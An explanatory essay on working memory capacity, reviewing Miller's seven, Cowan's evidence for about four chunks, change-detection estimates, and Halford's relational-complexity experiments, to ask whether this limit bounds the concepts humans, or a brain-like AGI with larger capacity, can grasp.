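# Working memory capacity as a bound on the concepts humans can grasp

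## What it means to grasp a concept, and what working memory is

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person keeps readily available for ongoing thought. Adults can usually hold only three or four separate items when a task stops them from silently rehearsing what they have seen or heard, according to Cowan's *Working Memory Maturation* (2016). Yet people understand general relativity, in which the shape of space, the flow of time and the distribution of matter all depend on one another, and mathematicians follow proofs that run to hundreds of pages. Either understanding does not require holding all the parts in mind at once, or a single item can contain a lot of information, or both.

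### The basic terms

People use working memory to remember a carried digit until they add the next column of figures, and to remember the start of a long sentence until they hear the end. Psychologists disagree about how much the term should cover. The 2017 review *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* describes a mental workspace in which a person stores, manipulates and updates information. Cowan leaves out the processing and counts only whatever keeps information temporarily accessible, so that researchers with rival theories of the mechanism can share a definition. The narrower definition suits a discussion of concepts because the relevant limit is how much a person can hold in mind.

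Long-term memory is the huge store of knowledge that a person keeps without having to think about it. The review *Working Memory From the Psychological and Neurosciences Perspectives* gives the use of language in reading and writing as an example. A newspaper reader knows the meanings of thousands of words, though hardly any of them were in mind a minute earlier. Working memory is more than the active part of this store. In an example from the 2017 review, anyone can repeat the made-up word "blontestaping" right after hearing it for the first time. The sounds are familiar but their order is new, so working memory has to hold that order for a second or two.

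A chunk is a group of elements, strongly associated in long-term memory, that working memory treats as one item. In Cowan's example, the letters I, R, S, C, I, A, F, B, I are hard to remember for someone who has never heard of the IRS, the CIA or the FBI. Someone who knows these American government agencies can remember the letters easily, because they need to hold only three chunks instead of nine letters. Capacity is the number of separate chunks a person can hold at once when the task prevents rehearsal and new grouping. This number does not by itself show how much knowledge the chunks represent.

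A binding is a temporary link between an item and its role, place or features. A waiter who remembers that the table ordered a coffee, a tea and a juice, but not who ordered which, has lost the bindings but not the items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) argues that working memory capacity limits how many of these links people can hold. In two experiments, each with twenty students, he showed lists of two to eight words on a screen, each word in its own frame, and then asked which word had appeared in a particular frame. The choices included other words from the list as well as new ones. Students made more mistakes on longer lists, and in nearly all the extra mistakes they picked another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but not where each had appeared, although one of the two statistical models that Oberauer fitted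 to the answers was consistent with some loss of the words themselves.

He concludes more broadly that capacity limits how complex a new relational structure can be. The word lists alone do not establish this. He also relies on earlier findings that people who are good at maintaining temporary bindings tend to score well on reasoning tests, but that correlation could have other explanations. If he is right, the limit bears directly on theories and proofs, because so much of a theory consists of how its parts relate to one another.

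A concept here is a mental representation that lets a person sort cases and draw conclusions about them. Cowan uses the example of a tiger, in its folk definition of a big cat with stripes. A child who is forming the concept may apply it to a house cat if they forget the size, to a zebra if they forget "cat", or to a lion if they forget the stripes. So the child needs to hold at least three properties in mind together. Similar examples led McLaughlin to suggest in 1963 that children come to understand more complex concepts because their immediate memory grows. The example is persuasive about learning a concept, but less so about using it afterwards. An adult has "tiger" as a single chunk, and even a child could check the three properties in turn, remembering only that all have matched so far. Whether a child who does that has grasped the concept depends on what grasping means.

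### Three senses of "grasp"

"Grasping" a concept can mean at least three things, and it is easy to switch between them mid-argument. *Holding at once* means having all the concept's parts, and the relations between them, in working memory at the same time. *Using as a chunk* means treating the concept as one item whose parts are not in mind but can be recovered. *Working through* means following the parts one after another, with or without paper or a computer.

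Long multiplication shows all three. To work out 47 × 36 on paper, a pupil multiplies 6 by 7 to get 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. Then 6 times 4 is 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28, so the first line reads 282. The second line, 47 × 30, is 1,410, and the two lines add up to 1,692. At any moment the pupil needs to keep in mind only a couple of digits, perhaps a carry, and the rule for the next step, because everything else is on the paper. A ten-year-old can do all this correctly without understanding why the second line ends in a zero.

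Seeing why the answer must be right is different from calculating it. A floor 47 tiles long and 36 tiles wide can be divided at 40 along the length and 30 across the width, which gives four rectangles of 1,200, 240, 210 and 42 tiles. Someone who holds all four in mind at once, each with the two numbers that produce it, can see that they cover the whole floor. That person can also see that the written method adds the same four pieces in two rows, since 240 + 42 = 282 and 1,200 + 210 = 1,410. This is already about as much as many people can manage without a drawing.

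A tiler pricing the job uses multiplication as a chunk. Length times width gives the number of tiles, and the number of tiles times the price gives the bill. Multiplication is one element in that thought, along with the price and the floor. If the customer queries the bill, the tiler can go back to the carried digits or the rectangles. The definition requires recoverable parts to distinguish a chunk like this from a bare label. Someone who has only heard the phrase "general relativity" also has a single item in mind when it is mentioned, but cannot recover any parts from it, and so does not grasp the theory in any of the three senses.

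Multiplying two three-digit numbers involves nine rectangles, and probably nobody can keep all nine, with their sizes, distinct in mind at once. Yet many people understand why long multiplication works for numbers of any length. They see the case with four rectangles and recognise that each further digit adds another strip of the same kind. Do they lack anything that a mind holding all nine at once would have? The same question applies, on a larger scale, to general relativity and the long proofs.

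### Descartes on running through a chain

The problem is much older than experimental psychology. Descartes described it and offered a remedy in *Rules For The Direction of The Mind*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method*, he probably wrote the work in the 1620s, never finished it, and never explicitly referred to it in his publications or letters.

Descartes recognizes two routes to certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. Intuition is a conception so clear that it leaves no room for doubt, and it takes in its object all at once. Deduction proceeds in steps, each clearly intuited, and gets its certainty from memory. He compares deduction to following a long chain. Nobody can take in every link at a glance, but a person who has gone along the chain and remembers that each link joins the next knows that the last is connected to the first.

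In Rule VII, Descartes illustrates the problem with long chains of reasoning. Suppose someone has learnt how the magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. This does not by itself show them how A relates to E, and they cannot form a precise idea of that relation without remembering all four. Descartes advises running through the series repeatedly in one continuous movement, until he passes from first to last so quickly that he hardly relies on memory and seems "to have a simultaneous intuition of the whole". He adds that this makes the understanding less slow and in a sense increases its scope.

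It is unclear what exactly has grown, because Descartes writes that he *seems* to see the whole at once, and a person could have that impression without holding every relation in working memory together. Suppose A is twice B, B is three times C, C is twice D, and D is five times E. Then A is 6 times C, 12 times D and 60 times E. Someone working along this chain has to hold only the result so far and the next relation, while the other relations can stay in long-term memory or on paper. He finishes with one fact, that A is 60 times E, which practice can turn into a chunk. The exercise may therefore teach him to work through the steps quickly and then to recall the chunk, even if he feels that he is holding everything at once. The *Rules* do not distinguish this from actually holding everything at once, and introspection is poor evidence for deciding between the two.

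Descartes clearly prefers seeing the whole, but he does not deny knowledge to someone who cannot. Some readers have taken the passage to mean that only seeing the whole counts. Gaukroger, in *Descartes' Conception of Inference*, reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking read it as giving deduction no real role in knowledge, and compared Descartes with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called proofs "gas". On that reading, a thinker works through the steps only to reach a view of the whole, and can then discard them. This fits Rule VII's hope of leaving memory almost nothing to do, but it fits the rest of the work less well. Rule III holds that people can know remote conclusions only by deduction, and Rule VII itself concedes that the understanding often cannot take in many separate data in one act, in which case an orderly enumeration must do.

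Descartes also noticed that the number of parts in a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty. In Rule XI he considers series in which every term is the same multiple of the one before, such as 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. Given 3 and 6, anyone can continue. Finding the number between 3 and 12 means thinking of two ratios together, and finding the two numbers between 3 and 24 is harder because it involves three. Finding the three numbers between 3 and 48 involves four ratios, but it is easier than the 3 and 24 case because it can be split into smaller problems. The thinker can find 12 from 3 and 48, then 6 from 3 and 12, and then 24 from 12 and 48, never dealing with more than two ratios at a time.

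Notation can also change the difficulty. A student today would call the common multiplier r, write 3 × r³ = 24, and find that r is 2. One letter with an exponent replaces the three ratios that Descartes expected people to conceive simultaneously. He would probably have approved, since Rule XVI recommends using very brief symbols for whatever a conclusion will need but the present step does not, so that the thinker can attend to one deduction without keeping the others in mind.

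### Brain-like AGI, and the question in two parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, including long projects, without human help. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses "brain-like AGI" in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* for an AGI that learns and thinks by principles similar to those of the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. Biology determines how many of these units a person has, but someone running a similar algorithm on computer chips could choose the number, so the size of the system's working memory might also be a design choice. However, Byrnes stresses that nobody knows how the cortex works, so nobody knows which setting,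 if any, determines how many chunks a mind can hold, and extra units might improve something else instead.

The first of two questions about human concepts is whether the limit on working memory also limits which concepts people can have. If having a concept means holding all of it in mind at once, there must be some limit, although a chunk can contain so much that it is hard to say which concepts are excluded. If it is enough to use the concept as a single chunk or to work through it in parts, the definitions do not settle whether there is a limit, because both methods require only a few items in working memory at a time.

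The other part is whether a mind with a larger working memory would have concepts beyond that cap. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asks a similar question about brain size. He observes that around 100 billion neurons are enough for human language, while a cat's far smaller number apparently is not. He asks what 100 trillion would make possible, and whether people could even imagine understanding it. Neuron count and working memory capacity are different quantities, so the two questions could have different answers. A mind that held forty chunks could keep all nine rectangles in view at once, and could do the same with many structures that people have to take piece by piece. It might have concepts that no amount of chunking and working through would give a human, or it might reach the same concepts sooner and with less need to write things down.

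## How the limit of about four chunks was measured

Most people associate short-term memory with the number seven. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made the number famous by describing two kinds of experiment that gave results close to it. In one kind, listeners identified tones by pitch. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. Experiments with loudness, saltiness and the size of squares gave similar results. In the other kind, people heard a list of items, one per second, and could usually repeat about seven.

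Miller at first suspected that a single limit on information explained both results. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a thousand carries about 10 bits, so a memory limited to 23 bits would hold only two or three such words. But when the psychologist Hayes tested this, people remembered about five words, and only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. The span changed far less than the theory predicted, so Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

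Sidney Smith demonstrated this with binary digits. The string 101000100111001110 is too long for most people to repeat, but someone who has learnt to rename each group of three digits (101 as 5, 000 as 0, 100 as 4, and so on) has to remember only 504716. After drilling himself in such codes, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

Miller's figures for memory ranged from five to nine depending on the material, and he suspected that the agreement between the two kinds of experiment was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, later called the number seven a rhetorical device, and Miller's text supports that reading. Miller's serious claim was about chunks, but an ordinary span test cannot establish how many chunks a person holds. Someone who repeats seven digits may have held seven chunks, or may have grouped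 the digits into a three and a four while silently rehearsing part of the list.

### Cowan's case for four

Cowan argued that average recall falls to between three and five chunks when an experiment stops people from grouping and rehearsing. He thinks the ordinary span combines several processes. For example, a person might recall eight items by rehearsing five and holding only the other three in attention. To find the part limited by the number of chunks, he collected evidence from four kinds of situation.

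In some experiments, people see or hear too much at once to rehearse or group it. Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second, and people could report about four letters whatever the size of the array. On other trials, a tone after the flash indicated which row to report. If the tone came immediately, people could report most of that row, so nearly all the letters must have been available briefly in a fading sensory image. If it came a second later, they could report about 1.3 letters from the row, which again amounts to about four across three rows.

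In a second group of experiments, researchers directly prevented people from rehearsing items or forming new groups. In a third group, Cowan looked for a sudden drop in performance. For example, Mandler and Shebo found that people who briefly see one to four dots almost never miscount them, while each further dot adds about 15 percentage points to the error rate. The last kind of evidence is indirect. When Broadbent asked people to name the Seven Dwarfs or the countries of Europe, the names came in bursts of two to four, and occasionally five, as if people were filling a small store from long-term memory, emptying it and filling it again.

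These results give about the same number, but they may have different causes. *The magical number 4 in vision* (2001), a commentary published with Cowan's article, argues that the limits in visual tasks are distinct from those in other kinds of memory. Counting dots at a glance may depend on how many objects the visual system can pick out, without using a memory store. If so, some of the fours on Cowan's list are coincidences, much like Miller's sevens. The recall experiments are better evidence because they test memory for words and digits directly.

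### Recall with rehearsal blocked

In a typical experiment of this type, the experimenter uses the same small set of one-syllable words on every trial, so associations from earlier trials are little help in remembering the order of the current list. The participant hears five of the words while whispering "the, the, the", which hinders silent rehearsal, and then repeats the list in order. Cowan estimated capacity by adding up the proportion of correct answers at each position. In one experiment from 1975, people were right about 70% of the time at each of five positions, which gives 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 words.

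Comparing memory for short and long words can show whether whispering prevents rehearsal. People ordinarily remember more short words than long ones, probably because they can say more of them to themselves before the first ones fade. With whispering and a small, repeated set of words, this advantage disappears, as expected if rehearsal no longer contributes. Cowan found nine studies that met his conditions and derived 17 estimates from them. All but one fell between three and five, and most were between three and four. The exception was 2.4, from a study in which an almost identical condition gave 3.4.

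Another method makes the end of the list unpredictable. In 1959, Pollack and colleagues read out lists of 25 to 40 digits. When a list stopped, participants wrote down as many of the most recent digits as they could, in their correct places. Rehearsal helped little because the lists were long and participants didn't know when they would end. Participants recalled an average of 4.2 digits.

In 1999, Cowan and his colleagues had people play a computer game that involved matching pictures whose names rhymed, while ignoring digits played through headphones. Only 16 times in a session, the game vanished and they had to report the digits they had just heard. Adults placed about 3.5 digits correctly, whether the list was long or short. When they paid attention to the digits, they averaged 5.4 and did better on longer lists. Individual adults' scores on the ignored lists ranged from about two to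 almost six. The highest scorer had apparently ignored the digits as told, because that person's score did not rise with the length of the list. First graders averaged 2.3 digits and fourth graders 3.0.

The agreement between these estimates is impressive, but Cowan partly shaped it by choosing which experiments to count. For the whispering studies, he excluded made-up words, words of several syllables, printed words and lists read out in groups. He had a reason for each exclusion. A made-up word, for example, may take up several chunks because its syllables are not yet associated. But few of the original researchers had measured chunks directly. Cowan inferred from the task's design that each word was one chunk, and took the agreement between the estimates as support for that inference.

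A few results for material that people cannot rehearse also fall below the range of three to five chunks. In one study, people held an estimated 2.0 proverbs, and in another, Chinese readers recalled 2.7 of the components that make up written characters. Cowan suggests that the first estimate subtracted too much for long-term memory and that the components in the second study were too easily confused, but he admits that the second explanation is speculative. Three to five is a good description of the average adult in these tasks, but four is not an exact constant.

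### Change detection and the formula for K

Luck and Vogel popularised the standard visual test with an experiment published in 1997. Participants saw between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen for nine tenths of a second, and then a second set of squares that was either identical or had one square in a new colour. They only had to say whether anything had changed. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. Asking for a single yes-or-no answer avoids a problem with Sperling's task, in which writing down the first letters might make people forget the rest.

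In a common variant, the experimenter tests only one square, so the participant knows which one might have changed. Cowan and two colleagues worked out how to estimate capacity from the answers. Suppose that a person holds *k* of the *N* squares. The tested square is one of these with probability *k*/*N*, and in that case the person answers correctly. Otherwise they guess, and say "changed" with probability *g*. The hit rate *H* is how often they say "changed" when the colour did change, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often they say it when the colour did not:

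*H* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*

*F* = (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*

Guessing adds the same amount to both rates, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves *H* − *F* = *k*/*N*, and the estimate of capacity is

*K* = *N*(*H* − *F*).

With eight squares, 70% hits and 20% false alarms, *K* is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4. In this model, the person remembers four of the eight squares and so recognizes half of the changes. When asked about a square they don't remember, they guess "changed" 40% of the time, which adds 20 percentage points to the hits and accounts for all the false alarms.

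Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2011), in *How to measure working memory capacity in the change detection paradigm*, show that this formula applies only when the experimenter tests a single square. If any square might have changed, a person who notices no change still has to consider the squares they did not store, and the right estimate becomes *N*(*H* − *F*)/(1 − *F*). The same 70% and 20% would then give a capacity of five. Researchers had often treated the two formulas as interchangeable. In single-square data from 52 eleven-year-olds, the single-square formula gave a nearly constant capacity as the number of squares increased, while the other formula made capacity seem to grow.

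*K* also cannot be larger than the number of squares on the screen. If three people have capacities of three, four and five, their true average is four, but a test with four squares will put it at 3.67. This limit affects the scores in *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance* (2025), which averaged each participant's *K* over displays of three, six and eight squares. The median score was 3.16 and the range was 1.78 to 4.89. Someone who could hold five squares would be expected to score only about 4.3, because their *K* on the three-square display could not exceed three.

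Lapses of attention can also make capacity look smaller than it is. In an earlier experiment that Rouder and colleagues describe, 23 people did the task with only two items, and each made at least one mistake in 180 trials. Taken literally, the model implies that none of them could hold two items. Researchers can correct for this by estimating how often people were paying attention as well as how much they could hold.

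### Does the limit count chunks?

Luck and Vogel also tested whether the number of features matters. They showed bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap in the middle. People watching for a change in any of the four features did as well as those watching for a change in only one. People could apparently retain sixteen features from four objects, which suggested that the limit applies to whole objects.

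Luria and Vogel (2011) report two challenges to this conclusion. The result may not extend to much more complex objects, and several studies found that people do not store two features of the same type, such as two colours, as a single object. The experiment with the bars is therefore good evidence that people can store a colour and an orientation together with little extra use of capacity, but weaker evidence that any object counts as one item, however complex.

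A better test would control what people's chunks are. In *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task*, Cowan, Chen and Rouder (2004) did this by teaching people pairs of words, some with more training than others, before asking them to recall lists that contained the words. More training led people to recall more words, but the number of chunks they recalled stayed about the same, counting a recalled pair as one chunk and a word recalled without its partner as another. For example, someone who could recall four unconnected words might, after training, recall two pairs and two single words, which is six words but still four chunks.

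A similar result holds for sentences, which are much larger units. In 2008, Gilchrist, Cowan and Naveh-Benjamin asked younger and older adults to repeat sets of unrelated spoken sentences. The older adults recalled fewer chunks, but their chunks were no smaller, which is hard to explain if memory is limited by the total number of words. Herbert Simon had informally tested himself in a similar way in 1974. He could reliably recall three familiar phrases such as "four score and seven years ago", and sometimes four, but only about seven separate one-syllable words. Simon was the only subject and knew what he was looking for, so the experiment with trained pairs carries more weight.

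### Fixed slots or a shared resource

Psychologists still disagree about what happens when people see more items than they can remember accurately. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes the two main theories. According to the "slots" theory, memory has a fixed number of places, usually about four. People remember the items in those places precisely, but know nothing about the rest and have to guess. According to the "resource" theory, there is no limit on the number of items, but they all share one supply of memory. Each additional item makes the memory of the others less precise, and with enough items, the memories are so imprecise that they look just like guesses.

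To distinguish between the theories, Zhang and Luck asked people in 2008 to pick a remembered colour on a colour wheel, so they could measure how far off each answer was. As the slots theory predicts, when the number of colours rose from three to six, many more answers were scattered around the wheel at random, but the answers based on memory did not become noticeably less precise.

In the same year, Bays and Husain reported the opposite pattern. They asked people to judge which way an item had moved or turned, and precision fell as soon as there were two items instead of one, with no sudden change around four. They later reported perfect performance with large numbers of coloured squares. Thiele, Pratte and Rouder (2011) call this perhaps the most forceful challenge to the slots theory, since a person with four slots should have failed. But the test came only half a second after the squares,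 and in Sperling's experiment people could still draw on a sensory image for most of a second, so some of the success may have come from that image.

Later studies did not settle the matter, and one researcher, Edward Awh, co-wrote prominent papers favouring each side. In 2014, van den Berg, Awh and Ma compared 32 models on data from ten experiments. The best-fitting models let precision vary continuously across items and trials. The number of remembered items probably varied too, and its average in the best model was 6.4, well above four. Three years later, Adam, Vogel and Awh had people report all six items in a display instead of just one. For about three of the six, the answers were indistinguishable from random guesses, and people generally knew when they were guessing. This is the most direct evidence for a limit on the number of items. Defenders of the resource theory can still argue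 that some of the six memories were too weak for any experiment of this kind to detect.

The dispute also affects *K*, because the formula assumes that a person either remembers an item perfectly or not at all. If so, when someone becomes more willing to say "changed", their hits and false alarms should rise by equal amounts, and a graph of one against the other should be a straight line. *An assessment of fixed-capacity models of visual working memory* (Rouder, Morey and colleagues, 2008) found such lines. *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory* (Williams, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier data of this kind are too limited to distinguish a line from a curve. In its experiments, participants' confidence ratings fitted a model in which memories vary continuously in strength. Changing only the instructions, so that people answered more or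 less cautiously, could also raise *K* by about 30%.

For example, suppose that memory strength follows the simplest continuous model, with two bell curves of equal width, and that a person who sees eight squares has 75% hits and 25% false alarms. Their *K* is 4. If they become cautious enough to make only 5% false alarms, the model predicts about 38% hits, and *K* falls to about 2.7 even though they remember just as much as before. *K* therefore depends partly on how cautious a person is, so comparisons between groups that differ in caution may be misleading. There could still be a limit on the number of items, because a person could remember only a few items but remember some of them more strongly than others.

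The material matters as well. In 2016, Brady, Störmer and Alvarez found that people who had more time to look could store more pictures of real objects, while their memory for plain colours soon stopped improving. Recordings of brain activity during the delay suggested that people were actively holding the extra objects, not recalling them from long-term memory. Two groups disputed the advantage for objects in 2020. Li and colleagues found that extra time helped with both kinds of material, and Quirk, Adam and Vogel found that it gave no special advantage for objects. Even if the advantage is real, it need not mean that people have more slots. A familiar object has a name, a use and a typical setting, any of which may help a person to recognize it, while coloured squares have less to tell them apart.

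### What the number counts

The limit in these tasks may not apply to the items themselves. In the experiment with ignored digits, Cowan and his colleagues also scored the answers without regard to order. Adults then got over 90% of the digits right on lists of four to six, so the number they recalled rose with the length of the list instead of staying fixed. No digit appeared twice in a list, so guessing was easier on longer lists, which makes this result less striking. Still, Cowan concluded that the limited store may hold the links between digits and their positions, while the digits stay available elsewhere. Oberauer's results with word lists also suggest this, because people remembered the words but confused their positions.

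The supposed working memory limit of about four also appears in recall from long-term memory. Two of Cowan's critics, Nairne and Neath, had people rate words for pleasantness and later put each list back in order from memory. People could do this half the time with lists of 3.75 words on average. Cowan replied that people have to bring anything they recall into attention first, whether they learnt it a second or an hour ago, so the same limit should appear in both cases. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because finding a limit of four in long-term recall no longer counts against it.

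These experiments don't show a limit on how much a single chunk can contain. The five words that Hayes's listeners remembered contained about fifteen speech sounds, and Simon's three phrases contained many more. Cowan thinks that a chunk could in principle keep growing gradually without limit, since it takes up one place whatever its size. He expects a limit only on chunks that people form on the spot. These should have about four members, because a person has to attend to all the members at once to link them.

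## How many related variables people can take in together

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) distinguish storing information from reasoning with it, and argue that the limit on reasoning is the number of variables a person can relate to one another in a single step. In their example, someone adding 79 and 86 in their head has to consider the 9 and the 6 together to get 15, because neither digit determines the answer alone, but then only has to store the 5 while adding the tens. The limit on related variables may matter more for concepts than the limit on remembered items, since someone can remember every part of a theory without seeing how the parts depend on one another.

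### From one variable to four

Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must consider together in one mental step because splitting or chunking the relation would lose information the step needs. "Is a dog" has one variable, which "Fido" can fill. "Bigger than" has two, the larger thing and the smaller one. A love triangle has three, two people and the person they both love. Addition also has three, and anyone who knows that x + y = z can find any of the numbers from the other two.

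Halford and colleagues give proportion, a/b = c/d, as an example of a relation among four variables. If 3/4 = 9/d, then d is 12. Doubling a to 6 halves d to 6, while doubling b or c instead raises d to 24. Someone who understands proportion can work out, without any particular numbers in mind, how any of the four terms changes when another changes and the other two stay fixed.

Everyday choices can have the same structure. Suppose a couple choose restaurants according to how much money they have. An important occasion makes them pick somewhere more expensive, especially when they have plenty of money. Hunger also makes them spend more, unless they are really poor. Their choice depends on three variables, and the effects of the occasion and hunger both depend on how much money they have.

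A task can be long without being complex in this sense. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each step involves very few variables. Halford and colleagues therefore rate a task by its most demanding step, assuming the person uses the easiest strategy available to humans.

Halford and colleagues expected a limit of about four variables because people can hold about four chunks. In "John played cricket at the oval on Sunday", the player, the game, the place and the day can each vary independently, and each is also a chunk. If variables and chunks are the same kind of unit, a limit on one is also a limit on the other. This argument relies on a resemblance between the two, so it needed a separate test. Halford and colleagues also describe the limit as soft. People may be able to relate five or more variables if they accept more mistakes. This could be useful in creative work, when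 nobody yet knows how to chunk the problem or divide it up.

### Relations that do not come apart

Counting the slots in a relation can make it look more complex than it is. Halford and colleagues illustrate this with facts that have three slots, for person, game and place. John plays tennis at the school and football in the park, and Mark plays football in the park. Because tennis is always at the school and football is always in the park, two simpler lists hold the same information, one of who plays which game and one of where each game takes place.

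Now suppose that Mark also plays football at the school. The list of who plays what stays the same, but football is now played in two places, so combining the lists wrongly implies that John plays football at the school. A third list, of who goes where, would not help, because John plays tennis at the school. To work out who plays which sport where, a person has to consider all three variables together.

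A reader may also have to work out several relations in a sentence at once. "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased hid" is grammatical, but most people can't follow it at normal reading speed. On paper, a reader can start in the middle and work outwards: the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the mouse, and the mouse hid. Halford and colleagues analyse a sentence of the same form about a boy, a girl and a man. The reader has to find a subject for each of three verbs and an object for two of them. English nouns have no endings to mark subject or object, so the reader cannot be sure of any of these roles before understanding the whole sentence.

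"The mouse that the cat that the dog bit chased hid" is hard to follow because the reader has to hold three nouns in mind before reaching any of the verbs. "The dog bit the cat that chased the mouse that hid" describes the same events but is easy, because the reader can finish with each verb before reaching the next. Someone who has decoded the nested version on paper knows exactly what it means, but may still be unable to keep the nouns and verbs matched up when rereading it.

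Habit probably also contributes to the difficulty. In 2010, Vasishth and colleagues found that English speakers read doubly nested sentences more easily when one of the verbs was missing, even though this made the sentence ungrammatical. German speakers, who are used to clauses that end in several verbs, slowed down at the error. If the difficulty depended only on how many nouns readers had to remember before reaching their verbs, the two groups should have behaved the same way.

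### The experiment with bar graphs

To find the limit, Halford needed problems that people could not easily divide into parts, so he used interactions between variables in statistics. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In an informal survey for the 1998 article, Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students how complex an interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said an interaction between two variables, fourteen said three and six said four. This was weak evidence, because people may misjudge their own abilities.

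*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain, reports an experiment in which participants saw bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, such as people's taste in cakes. Each graph came with an incomplete verbal description, and participants had to choose the wording that made it match the graph. The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of this kind of data.

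Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 60 and frozen chocolate cake 50, but fresh carrot cake 70 and frozen carrot cake 40. They prefer fresh cake by 10 points for chocolate and by 30 for carrot. This 20-point difference is a two-way interaction, which a bar graph can show with four bars. A three-way interaction might add icing. If the preference for fresh cake is 20 points larger for carrot than for chocolate when the cakes are iced, but only 5 points larger when they are plain, then icing changes how much the flavour affects the preference. A four-way interaction could add whether the cake is for a party. The reader would then have to consider how parties change the effect of icing on the effect of flavour on the preference for fresh cake.

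Each variable had two levels, so every extra variable doubled the number of bars. To keep the amount of material the same, the experimenters compared each three-way problem, which had eight bars, with a pair of two-way problems, which had four bars each. They likewise compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, and they equalized the amount of text. Participants therefore had about as much to look at and read in either case, but the single problem required them to relate more variables at once.

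In a study by Halford and his colleagues, participants were significantly slower and less accurate with interactions among four variables than among three, and they did no better than chance with five. Their confidence also fell as the problems became more complex, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Halford recalled comments on the four-variable problems such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". He and his colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

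The comparison between three-way and four-way problems is the best evidence here because it separates the number of related variables from the amount of material. The five-way result is harder to interpret because a five-way graph needs 32 bars, and the size of the display may have added to the difficulty. The participants' experience makes it unlikely that they didn't understand graphs, but it also means the result may overestimate what most people can do.

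The number four is also less certain than it seems. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction involved four variables and a four-way interaction five. In the 2005 experiment, a four-way interaction counted as four variables. The two counts are compatible because the descriptions encouraged participants to treat "people prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes" as a single chunk, combining the outcome with the first variable. The result is a limit of four only if participants used this chunk, which the experimenters had supplied.

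The experiment does not rule out people working out a larger interaction in steps. In a four-way problem with 16 bars, someone could subtract the bars in pairs to get eight differences, then subtract those in pairs to get four, then two, then one. That takes 15 subtractions, each involving only two numbers and their difference. A five-way problem would take 31. The person would get the right number but might struggle to explain what it meant for cakes. Halford went further than his evidence when he told the University of Queensland that people would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians routinely calculate with five-dimensional spaces. His experiment supports a limit on how many variables people can hold at once, but it does not show whether understanding requires holding them all at once.

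### One limit or two?

Cowan's experiments measured how many items people can store, and Halford's measured how many variables they can relate. In *Separating cognitive capacity from knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) propose that the two limits are related. They define the memory limit by the number of items a person can keep active, and the reasoning limit by the number of relationships between elements. They argue that both kinds of task give orderly estimates of capacity when experimenters stop people from recoding the material. They suggest that both limits may come from a limited ability to form and keep bindings.

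Oberauer also attributes the limit to bindings, based on his evidence from word lists. In reasoning, bindings connect things to their roles in a relation. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* uses the example of a mountain being larger than a molehill. To understand this, a person has to link "mountain" to the role of the larger thing and "molehill" to the role of the smaller. Someone who can maintain only a few of these links will lose track of the roles in complex relations.

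The limit of about four in both kinds of task could be a coincidence, like Miller's two sevens. If the tasks share a limit, people who do well on one kind should also do well on the other, and to some extent they do. *Relational knowledge* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 2010) reports that working memory accounts for about half of the differences between people in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It also reports that working memory is related to reasoning even after researchers control for processing speed and for the demands of storage and processing.

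Other estimates are lower. *The Impact of Symmetry* cites a meta-analysis by Ackerman and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.47 between working memory and reasoning after correcting for measurement error, which means the two share about 22% of their variance. Even the studies with the strongest correlations found that they shared no more than half. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* also distinguishes between the two. An imperfect correlation is compatible with a shared limit, because reasoning tests also reward knowledge and good strategies. But it is equally compatible with two separate limits that tend to go together, for example because some people concentrate better than others.

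Brain imaging has not settled the question either. *An fMRI study of relational complexity effects in a kanji pair list recognition task* compared memory for single Japanese characters with memory for pairs. The pairs condition used fewer different characters but produced more activity in areas usually associated with executive control and visual storage. The researchers concluded, against Cowan, that capacity depends on the relations between items as well as their number. But participants averaged 2.8 errors with pairs and 6.2 with single characters, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the errors don't suggest that the pairs were harder.

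### Splitting problems into steps

The main objection to relational complexity is that people rarely have to take in a whole relation at once, because they can divide it into steps. Several psychologists who commented on the 1998 article raised versions of this objection, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*.

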